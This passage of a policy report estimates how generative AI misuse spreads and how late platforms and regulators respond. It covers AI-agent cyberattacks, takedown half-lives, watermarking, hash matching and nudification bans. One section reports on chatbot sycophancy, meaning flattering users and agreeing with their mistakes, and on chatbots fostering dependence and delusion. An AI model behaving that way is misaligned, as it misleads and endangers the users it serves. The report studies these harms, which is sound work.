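Attacks on computers have changed more quickly. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in these attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or model access from illegal resellers, with hacking frameworks that security testers had built for their own work. These frameworks let a model act as an *agent*, carrying out a series of steps by itself. The framework now getting the most attention was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

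The NCSC found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. The frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, and standard good practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. But agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, so they can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A provider that tested only whether its model could invent new kinds of attack would have missed this rise.

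Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, gives some idea of how fast attackers can work with AI. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another took login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. As recently as February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. People still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases, but lone criminals were running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

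Anthropic says it picked these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what is typical. The 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 560 of them (67.3 percent) used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This sample is also biased, because malware is probably easier to notice than a request for help with an e-mail.

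Bengio and colleagues considered it uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because cause and effect are hard to establish. The NCSC's finding is good evidence that the scale has since increased, but weaker evidence about severity.

### Harm to the person typing

A chatbot can also harm a user who has no wish to misuse it. Bengio and colleagues describe users who became emotionally dependent or delusional, and some who took their own lives, after long interactions with chatbots. Investigations continue, and individual cases can't show how much the chatbot contributed, because people already in distress may be more likely to confide in one.

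Developers often train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, and people may rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. This training can plausibly produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and go along with their mistakes. Products tuned to keep people talking can also foster dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs.

Short conversations with a chatbot can change what people believe. In a study of 2,190 people, three exchanges with a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. That change was arguably good, but a chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief may also be able to talk them into one. In another study, of 1,242 people answering trivia questions, a chatbot shifted beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. Neither study measured how chatbots affect people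 in a crisis.

The forecast for this kind of harm depends on the number of users, and very small rates matter. Suppose a service has 100 million weekly users and one in 100,000 has a conversation that makes a crisis worse. That is 1,000 people a week. If a provider tests 1,000 realistic conversations before launch and the rate is the same for each, it has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one such case. To have a 95 percent chance, it needs n conversations, where

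(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

Short test conversations would probably miss more of a chatbot's persuasive effect, because people who talk to AI systems for longer and in more personal ways are more likely to find them persuasive. Since there is no misuser to ban, the provider has to change how the chatbot behaves.

### Slower than images, with an exception

Little of this misuse grew as fast as the Grok flood, in which the number of images rose fourteenfold within nine days. DC Weekly switched to AI ten months after ChatGPT's launch, and its output then rose by a factor of 2.4. The top score in OpenAI's reports on influence operations took more than two years to rise from 2 to 5. One would expect slower growth from a generator without Grok's built-in audience.

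Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-generated text in real disinformation datasets increased after ChatGPT's release, so some use did begin early. The increase doesn't show whether anyone believed the text.

The exception is the rise in cyberattacks, which the NCSC noticed within about three months. The hacking frameworks packaged a general ability so that people with less skill could use it, much as undressing websites did for Stable Diffusion. The models had been available for some time by then, so a model's release date may be a poor guide to when its misuse will rise sharply.

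The flood of convincing AI-generated lies that many people predicted has been hard to find. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated items make up only around 1 percent of the content flagged as misleading on social media, though the true share could well be higher because AI-generated text is hard to recognise. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India with the same title as Wack and colleagues' paper, found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian influencers and political consultants often made their use of it obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The interviews may understate deception, since people who deceive their audiences have little reason to admit it.

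### What the logs leave out

Providers see misuse only on their own systems, and they seldom learn what users do afterward. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, and OpenAI learned from the report that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had not returned, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign. The wider effort had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own computers, where no provider could see the requests.

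Attackers can also use stolen access. One attacker in Anthropic's report used a victim's key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those requests would have appeared in the provider's records as coming from a paying customer.

Counts of disrupted operations are also difficult to interpret. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks disrupted between February 2024 and October 2025. That total can grow because misuse increases or because the company hires more investigators. It also overrepresents careless misusers, such as the scam workers who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

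### What to estimate before release

For deliberate misuse, a provider needs to estimate how much the new model adds to what people can already do:

extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the new model − success rate with the best substitute)

One more model that writes fluent English adds little to fraud in English, but the first model to write fluently in a smaller language could let scammers who don't speak it target a whole country. Providers should therefore estimate misuse separately for each language and each stage of the misuser's work. They can ask which stage the model makes easy, what will then limit the misuser, and whether a platform, a phone company or a bank controls that limit. If nobody does, providers should assume that misuse will grow.

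For cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks, the success rate alone can be misleading. If two models can both break into a test network, but one takes three hours and the other three weeks, the faster one lets the same person attack 168 times as many targets in the same time. Providers therefore need to measure time and cost as well, using the best frameworks outsiders can download. A second forecast should assume that someone will package the model for beginners within months, even if nobody has done so by launch.

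When a chatbot harms its own user in conversation, it makes no sense to subtract the harm that a substitute tool would have caused. Someone who drifts into a delusion over weeks of chatting did not go looking for a model that would encourage it, and might never have found another. To forecast this kind of harm, the provider has to estimate how many of its users will be children or people in distress, how long their conversations will last, and how often the chatbot will make things worse.

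## Estimating how late platforms will act, and what marking output can change

After a harmful image or text leaves the generator, the next party that can limit the damage is usually the platform where somebody posts it. Platforms often act only after a report, and by then most of the people who will ever see the post may already have seen it. A provider that relies on platforms to catch what its own filters miss should therefore estimate how many views a removal is likely to prevent.

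### The half-life of a post

Suppose a post attracts views at a rate that halves every h hours. This period is the post's half-life. From any moment t onward, the curve of views has the same shape as the whole curve but is lower by a factor of 2^(−t/h), so the total still to come is smaller by the same factor. Removing the post at t prevents those remaining views:

share of lifetime views prevented = 2^(−t/h)

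Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid report. If the half-life of the image's viewing rate is six hours, the rate halves eight times before the deadline, and removal at the deadline prevents 1/256, or 0.4 percent, of the views that would have followed the report. With a half-life of two days, it prevents 50 percent.

*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) measured the half-life on Twitter, now X, by checking the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours and again after a day. The median half-life was 79.5 minutes. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes half-lives for other platforms from work by S. M. Graffius. The table shows the formula's results for these figures.

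| Platform and half-life | Views prevented by removal after 2 hours | After 48 hours | After 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, 79.5 minutes | 35% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Facebook, 105 minutes | 45% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Instagram, 20 hours | 93% | 19% | Almost none |
| YouTube, 8.8 days | 99% | 85% | 19% |

The half-lives are rough estimates. Graffius puts Twitter's at 24 minutes, less than a third of Pfeffer and colleagues' figure. For Facebook, *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that 90 percent of engagement came within 30 hours of posting, which fits a half-life of about nine hours. Even with that half-life, removing a post after two days would prevent only 2.5 percent of its engagement. The paper also found that when Facebook began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack on the US Capitol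 in January 2021, the removals disrupted less than 1 percent of predicted engagement.

### Why late removal still does something

The formula underestimates how many views a late removal can prevent, because real views don't keep halving at a constant rate. With a half-life of 79.5 minutes, a tweet would get only about one in 280,000 of its views after the first day. But about a third of the tweets that Pfeffer and colleagues followed gained more than 10 percent in views between the first day and the third, and one in 18 gained more than 50 percent.

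Schneider and Rizoiu use a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In their model, the share of a post's direct reactions still to come at time t is

(c / (c + t))^θ

where c is a short waiting time, which they set at 30 seconds, and θ controls how quickly people forget the post. They fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022 under two political hashtags. For #climatescam, the typical half-life was 7.5 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. After 24 hours, about 14 percent of the direct reactions were still to come. Under simple halving there would be practically none, since the rate would have halved 192 times.

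Reactions also set off further reactions. If each post leads directly to n more on average, a cascade totals 1/(1 − n) posts, including the original. For #climatescam, n was 0.75, giving a cascade of four posts. Removing each harmful post 24 hours after it appears lowers n to about 0.65 and the total to 2.8, a reduction of 29 percent. For #americafirst, where n was 0.44, the reduction was 13 percent. Moderation achieves a larger percentage reduction when material is more contagious, because preventing one repost also prevents the posts that would have followed.

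The same equations give a reduction of 47 percent for #climatescam if removal takes one hour and 26 percent if it takes 48. A platform that has missed the first day therefore loses little more by missing the second. The model optimistically assumes that moderators find every harmful repost, and neither hashtag concerns intimate images. I would trust the exact percentages less than the overall pattern, which is that a provider's speed matters most in the first few hours.

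Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took a day on average, illegal content reached about 60 percent fewer people. One reason the result is so much better than the halving formula suggests is that an average of a day includes many posts removed much sooner. If removal times vary at random around an average T, in the pattern that Truong and colleagues assumed, the halving formula becomes

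share of views prevented = m / (m + T)

where m is the average age of a post when someone views it, about 1.44 times the half-life. With a six-hour half-life and an average delay of 48 hours, removal prevents 15 percent of views, compared with 0.4 percent if the platform removes everything at exactly 48 hours. A provider that asks a platform how fast it works should therefore ask what share of harmful posts it removes within two hours, as well as the average.

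### What happens to a report

Truong and colleagues also estimated how long illegal posts stayed up in 2024, using a public database in which platforms record their removals under EU law. The average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. In the simulation, removal had no noticeable effect on how common illegal content was once the average delay passed about 46 days.

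YouTube's figure comes mostly from copyright cases, so it is weak evidence about intimate images. TikTok's average for those was also 6 days, based on 12,271 removals. Platforms record more than 99 percent of removals as breaches of their own rules, and the audit covers only the remainder they labelled illegal. Truong and colleagues left out X because its entries looked suspicious.

Much of the delay seems to come before anyone notifies the platform. Most platforms report a median reaction time of less than 24 hours after a notification, but a deadline that starts with the notification can't shorten the time before it. Suppose a woman finds and reports a fake of herself on Instagram after five days, and the platform then takes its full 48 hours. The t in the halving formula is then seven days, and removal prevents 0.3 percent of the views.

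Platforms don't act on some reports. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X with AI-generated nude pictures of five women who don't exist. They posted each picture from ten new accounts and waited at least ten days in case X acted by itself. Then they reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, after 20.3 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts. In three weeks, it removed none of the posts reported as non-consensual nudity.

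X handled pictures of the same woman in batches, so the 25 removals were not 25 independent decisions. But even if only the ten accounts count as separate cases, such a clean split would happen by chance once in 252 times. The posts averaged about eight views, so the audit can't show how X treats a fake that thousands of people have seen.

Copyright complaints are a poor remedy for most victims. Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph. X also passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture, so a woman who files a complaint could reveal her address to her abuser.

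The audit took place before the US 48-hour duty began, and no comparable test of removals seems to have appeared since. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. All but Apple had some way to report intimate fakes, but the check did not test whether reports led to removal. According to Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates complain that platforms don't reveal how they decide what to take down.

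X may not have changed completely. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reports on a study by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection from September, four months after the duty began. Faster removal can also lead platforms to remove too much. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that short deadlines and large fines encourage platforms to remove whatever anyone reports, including sexual content that adults made and posted willingly.

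### Copies and archives

In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues posted the same picture twice and reported one copy. The other stayed up, even when both were on the same account. If ten copies get equal views and a victim finds only one, removing it prevents a tenth of what the formula predicts.

Re-uploads can cancel the benefit altogether. Suppose that removal prevents a share s of each copy's views, but that each removal has a probability r of leading somebody to post the picture again. If every new copy would attract as many views as the first, the total is (1 − s)(1 + r + r² + …) times the views of a single copy left alone, so

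share of views prevented = (s − r) / (1 − r)

When s and r are both one half, removal prevents nothing. This is close to the worst case, since later copies will often reach fewer people who haven't seen the picture, but it shows why a platform needs to stop copies as well as remove the original.

Permanent archives, by contrast, make late removal more valuable. Suppose a fake gets 10,000 views in its first week and then five a day from people who search for the victim's name. Over ten years, the searches add about 18,000 views. Removing the picture after a month is too late to prevent the first 10,000 views, but it prevents 64 percent of the ten-year total. Those later viewers may also matter more to the victim. Techdirt (2026) points out that victims fear that anyone who looks them up, such as an employer or a new partner, will find the images.

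Many of these archives are small websites that ignore complaints. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of copyright complaints about intimate images, found that within 48 hours web hosts removed only 4 percent of the reported addresses, while Google dropped more than half from its search results. A search engine can therefore cut off much of the traffic to a page long before its host responds, although people who already have the link can still open it.

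Search engines can also keep listing a page after it is gone. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. Only eight members, all women, had a manipulated picture online at the time. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that no longer existed.

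### Sites that distribute models

The same problem is harder for platforms that share models, because every copy downloaded before a removal can still make any number of new pictures. Civitai hosted most of the models of identifiable people that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Its terms already prohibited intimate images of real people, but the researchers found enforcement lacking.

In May 2025, two and a half years after its launch, Civitai banned all models of real people under pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models of every kind. The models were still available there about seven weeks after the ban.

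Kamachee and colleagues also describe a separate website that archives material from Civitai to evade moderation. Medeiros and colleagues found people still sharing adapters of famous women on 4chan after the ban. The ban may still have deterred beginners, who now have to know where else to look, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Someone releasing an open-weight model can use the episode to estimate how late platforms will act. The largest distributor took years to ban an obvious category of misuse, and copies reappeared elsewhere within weeks.

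### How marks work

A provider can start marking its output on the day of release by attaching a label to each file as signed metadata, such as C2PA. The provider's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and a statement that an AI system made the picture. Anyone with the matching public key can check who issued the label and whether the file has changed since. But many platforms compress pictures on upload and save them as new files, which lose the label unless the platform deliberately copies it over.

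A generator adds an invisible watermark by making tiny changes across many pixels, and a detector looks for the pattern they form. Because the pattern is spread out, it can survive ordinary compression that would discard metadata. But the detector gives a statistical judgment, and a platform needs access to the right detector for each provider's watermark.

Text has no pixels to alter, so a watermark has to influence the choice of words. In a method published by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues in 2023, a secret rule splits the possible next tokens into two groups at each step, and the generator slightly favours one group. If the groups are equal in size, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about T/2 favoured ones, give or take √T/2. A detector therefore calculates

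z = (favoured tokens − T/2) / (√T/2)

A 200-token text with 140 favoured tokens has a z-score of 5.7, which would happen by chance about once in 100 million texts. A 20-token message with the same proportion has 14 favoured tokens, and chance alone would produce at least that many in about one message in 17. A text watermark may therefore identify a fake news article but is of little use on the short messages that open many scams.

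### Whether anyone sees the mark

A platform could check each upload for marks and show a label, or send marked pictures of politicians to a moderator before an election. This helps only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives the upload, and the platform looks for it and displays the result where people notice.

Audits from 2025 found failures at the start and end of this chain. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent. In October, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the footage was not real, and it did so in the video's description, which many people never open. Around the same time, Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them.

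A provider should therefore test its marks on the platforms its users are likely to choose, by uploading marked files, downloading them again and checking what remains of the marks. It should also check what an ordinary viewer sees. These tests take an afternoon and are better evidence of the likely benefit than a statement that every output carries a watermark.

Labels can also mislead, because people who get used to seeing them on AI-generated pictures may take an unlabelled fake for a photograph. This would remain a problem even if the big hosted services marked nearly all their output, since someone running an open-weight model can make pictures without any mark.

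### What a mark can do for the person depicted

A mark works against deception because it can correct the false belief that causes the harm. It can help a fraud victim as well as a voter, but only if the victim's phone or messaging app checks for it before the victim sends money.

A label does much less for someone depicted in an intimate fake. Viewers on forums for such images often know that the images are fake, and came for that reason. A label might help a teacher convince her employer that she never posed for the picture, but she still has to live with her colleagues having seen it.

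Marks could do more to help people shown in synthetic nude pictures if platforms used them to decide what to block. A platform that finds a provider's watermark in a nude picture knows that the picture is synthetic, and could block it until the uploader shows that any real person in it consented. The provider could also use the mark to confirm that its system made the picture, then search its logs for the account responsible. Both uses work only if the provider adds marks, and many undressing services have little reason to do so.

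### Matching known images

Hash-matching addresses re-uploads by comparing a hash of each new upload with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The kind of hash used in signed metadata changes completely after the smallest edit, so platforms use a *perceptual hash*, which stays similar when the picture looks similar. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average. Two pictures match if only a few of their 64 values differ.

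PhotoDNA is a well-known system of this kind for CSAM. StopNCII is a similar system for intimate images of adults, and it lets people create the hash on their own device so they don't have to send the picture to anyone. Li and colleagues call this approach a partial solution because edited copies can escape detection. Loosening the match catches more edited copies but also flags more innocent pictures. With 100 million uploads a day, a false-match rate of one in a million would wrongly flag 100 pictures a day.

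In the re-upload formula, matching lowers r, the share of removals that lead to another copy. If removal prevents half of each copy's views and r is 0.5, the benefit is zero. If matching blocks enough copies to lower r to 0.1, removal prevents 44 percent of views. The US 48-hour removal duty also covers what the FTC, which enforces it, calls "known identical copies". Meta told Indicator that it uses hashes to find such copies and prevent new ones.

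A generator weakens this defence because it can make a new picture as easily as someone can copy an old one. Each new fake of the same woman has its own hash, which isn't on the list until somebody finds and reports the picture. Techdirt notes that victims may be unable to keep up. Matching also doesn't help with material in private groups and disappearing messages that neither the victim nor a moderator sees.

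Providers can use hash matching on their own systems from the first day. A hash check can stop a user from uploading an existing abuse file to an AI tool if the file is already on a list. A hosted provider can also keep a record of what its generator produced, which platforms cannot do. If it discovers that a filter failed for six hours, it could hash the harmful adult images from that period and send the hashes to platforms before the victims know the images exist.

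## Estimating how late regulators will act, and what the law now requires

When a provider and the platforms both fail to stop a kind of misuse, governments can step in only if a law covers the harm. Passing a new law has taken years. Regulators who already had a suitable law contacted X within days of the Grok flood, but then took most of a year to get close to a decision. A forecast of how long misuse could continue should therefore estimate the time to pass a law separately from the time to enforce it.

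### From a new harm to a law that fits it

Stable Diffusion made photorealistic image generation available to anyone with suitable hardware in August 2022. Thirty-three months later, on 19 May 2025, President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had to start removing such images a year later. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images or CSAM has applied since 2 December 2026, more than four years after Stable Diffusion's release.

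By 2023, 48 US states had some law against intimate image abuse (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*). States began passing these "revenge porn" laws in the early 2010s, long before image generators. Congress failed to pass national bills in 2023 and 2024.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because lawmakers gave companies time to prepare. Congress gave platforms a year. The EU adopted its ban in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 8 July 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies then had four months before the ban applied.

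The EU's ban took only eleven months from the Grok flood. But the EU added it to a bill that the European Commission had already proposed, mainly to simplify the AI Act. A separate bill would probably have taken longer. For a harm that no current law covers, a provider should assume it will take at least a year, and more likely three or four, before a new law applies.

Broadly worded laws can shorten the delay before regulators act on a new kind of misuse. The European ban covers video and audio as well as images, so lawmakers won't need to pass a new law if people begin using voice generators to make sexual recordings of someone they know.

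### From an incident to a decision

The table counts days from 31 December 2025, when the number of images Grok posted on X jumped. The British dates up to January come from Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator.

| Date | Days | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 5 | Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January |
| 8 January | 8 | X limits the feature to paying users |
| 10 and 11 January | 10 and 11 | Indonesia blocks Grok, followed by Malaysia |
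| 12 January | 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 26 January | 26 | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
| 14 October | 287 | Ofcom announces that it has reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law |

Ofcom moved from first contact to a formal investigation in one week, which is fast for a regulator. But Grok had already posted about a million sexualised images of women by that first contact, based on the average of 200,000 a day implied by Conger and colleagues' count. The heaviest posting was over by the time the investigation opened.

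The investigation has since narrowed. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X changed its systems to keep pornography from children and from users who had not verified their age. Ofcom is therefore concentrating on how X handles illegal content and complaints. The same article cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

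The Commission may take longer. Its previous case against X, over matters such as the paid blue ticks, took almost two years and ended in a €120 million fine in December 2025. At that pace, a decision about Grok would come in early 2028.

Pressure can change a company's behavior much sooner than a formal decision can. X restricted the feature when regulators had done little more than write letters, although bad publicity may have mattered as much. The Philippines also blocked Grok within a week of Malaysia doing so, and all three countries restored access within about a month.

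The average delay then depends mostly on companies that refuse to give way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has an 80 percent chance of yielding to pressure after 10 days, and that a regulator otherwise needs 300 days to force it. The expected delay is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 68 days

and 60 of the 68 days come from the one case in five in which the company holds out. Someone judging a release should therefore pay as much attention to whether the company is likely to cooperate as to how quickly the regulator works.

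### Why decisions take so long

Before Ofcom can rule against a company, it has to gather evidence, send the company a provisional decision and consider its full reply. This process is reasonable, since the maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Blocking a site, or cutting off its payments and advertising, also requires a court order. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee, explains why this is slow. Ofcom can start the process only while a site is still breaking its duties, so a site can escape an order by blocking British visitors when Ofcom contacts it, then reopen later. Interim orders are meant to be quicker, but in practice they require about as much evidence as full ones.

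In the letter, Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom apply for an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the risk is urgent. Griffiths also proposes a power to demand temporary action from a company without going to court first. That power would have been useful in the first week of January, but it would also let a regulator interfere with lawful services on weaker evidence, and Griffiths accepts that it would need limits.

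Lawmakers also wrote many of the existing duties for companies that host material, before anyone had built a photo editor into a social network. Ofcom could investigate X under the UK act because people in Britain might see illegal images there. In January it was still assessing whether to investigate xAI under the same act. One of Ofcom's first six fines under the act went to a nudification site, but for lacking robust age checks. The US act has a similar gap because it covers publication, so it doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake and keeps it on a phone.

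Lawmakers also have trouble defining abuse in a way that excludes swimwear advertisements and medical pictures. The European ban covers realistic depictions of sexual activity or of "intimate parts", such as genitals and exposed female breasts. It excludes partly nude pictures in which those parts are covered. Many of the pictures in the Grok incident showed people in bikinis or underwear, so a generator could produce many similar pictures without breaking this ban. Other laws may still apply, especially if the person pictured is a child.

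The sites that cause much of the harm are often hard to identify or beyond a regulator's reach. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied one forum that seems to operate through Belize, often changes network providers and apparently ignores removal requests. The forum 4chan has challenged Ofcom's authority over it. Griffiths adds that collecting a fine from a foreign site with no British assets is particularly difficult. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest services, while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore.

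### A new law and a closed forum

On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump had already indicated he would sign. A week later the forum MrDeepfakes shut down, blaming a "critical service provider" that had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the Act caused the shutdown.

If the threat of prosecution and the loss of a major forum discourage people from making or sharing these images, activity on other forums should fall, or at least not grow. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this on 4chan and two other forums, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. They collected weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote.

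The difficulty is knowing what would have happened otherwise. The researchers used a method called *synthetic control*, which builds an imaginary comparison forum out of real ones. Each forum has sections for other kinds of pornography, which the law should affect much less. If y₁, y₂ and so on are the weekly posts in those sections, the estimate for the deepfake section is

expected posts = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃ + …

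The weights w are never negative and add up to one. The researchers chose them so that the estimate followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the vote. Any gap between the two after the vote is the estimated effect.

They checked each gap by repeating the calculation for every other section, as though the law had targeted that section instead. For example, if the deepfake section departs from its estimate more than any of 26 others, the probability that it ranks first by chance is 1 in 27. The third column of the table shows each gap divided by the section's average weekly posts over the whole period.

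| Section | Posts per week compared with the estimate | Share of an average week | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 32% | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737 | 47% | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 11% | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 8% | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | −13% | 0.17 |

New contributors also increased, by 111 a week on Website A and 11 a week in Website B's AI-generated section. The only decrease was in posts about celebrities on Website B, which chance could easily explain, though users may also have stopped choosing that label. The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, and 86.1 percent asked for synthetic sexual images. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, whom posters often described as wives, girlfriends, classmates or colleagues.

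The 4chan result is weaker than it looks, because with only ten sections to compare, the lowest probability the test could give was 0.10. A bigger doubt is that posting on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. A British deadline for platforms to assess illegal content fell on 16 March, and moving the start of the test to that date widened the gap slightly, to 763 posts a week. Users may have anticipated one law or the other. Generators were also improving quickly, which could have made the deepfake sections grow faster than other pornography even without the vote in Congress.

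Users moving from MrDeepfakes probably can't account for most of the increase. That forum had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been much more active in its last months, but the comparison suggests that the trade was growing as well as moving.

The study is therefore good evidence that activity on these three forums did not fall, and weaker evidence that the law or the closure made it rise. It covered the law's announcement, the closure of one forum and the first few months of criminal liability for people who publish the images, but it ended almost eight months before the removal duty began. The researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the forums. The duty may not help much on 4chan, where posts often disappear before anyone could process a removal request.

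Closing large sites has had similar results before. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. In 2018, two large American sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks of Congress passing laws against them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research showing that advertisements and visitors increased significantly on offshore sites within months.

### The European ban on its first day

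On the day the EU ban began, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Even if regulators had blocked all ten perfectly across the EU, about five-sixths of the worldwide visits would have continued.

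The test of the ten sites used a realistic AI-generated picture of someone who doesn't exist. None of the sites rejected it because of its content, and six returned a nude image for free. Their main protection was a box or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The ban concerns identifiable real people, so the test can't prove that the sites would have broken it. Using an unwilling person's photograph to find out would have been wrong. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the sites process photographs or a legally protected way to test the sites with donated photographs.

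One day is too soon to judge the ban, although the sites had had notice since July. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the missing site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. The authorities were barely ready either. Ireland's AI Office, which should take the lead in regulating companies such as Meta and Google, was five months old. Austria's Green party (Grüne), which campaigned for the ban, said in its press release *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026) that Austria had not yet named an enforcing authority.

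People can still easily reach such tools through search results. In their October audit, Shultz and colleagues found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" pages, which placed a link to an AI tool beside the politician's biography or portrait.

### Laws that change what companies build

Counting posts on forums that ignore the law may miss the law's main benefit. A company that expects a fine may add a filter before launch or drop a feature altogether, and forum data would not show the images this prevented. On this view, a law can be useful even if regulators always act too late to stop a surge of images.

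There is some evidence that laws and their enforcement change what companies do. Civitai announced changes to its content policy a few days before the House vote, though payment companies were also pressing it to change. Ofcom says its enforcement led pornography sites to add age checks, and led services that people had used to distribute CSAM to adopt hash-matching. These examples mostly concern hosts. Nobody seems to have measured how many generators were released with better filters because of a law.

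The incentive to add safeguards depends on the chance of punishment as well as its size. The maximum fine under the European ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face €70 million. If it expects a 5 percent chance of the full fine, its expected cost is €3.5 million, and a safeguard that removes that risk is worth buying if it costs less. An operator whom nobody can find has an expected fine close to zero, however high the maximum.

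Regulators can still pressure the companies that such operators depend on. Mantzarlis found that the nudification sites relied on Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban started how they were preventing the spread of these tools. A nudification service removed from an app store could lose many of its customers, but the experience with MrDeepfakes suggests that some users would find another service.

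### What a provider needs on the day of release

The strictest requirements for a generator are in the EU. The European Union regulation bans selling or supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery. It also bans a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. As a rule:

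banned = intended for it, or (foreseeable and reproducible, with inadequate safeguards)

After the flood of Grok images, a company releasing an editor for photographs of people could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen such misuse, so whether its release is legal will depend mostly on its safeguards. The regulation's introduction suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and giving people a way to report it. These are examples, so a provider doesn't necessarily need all of them.

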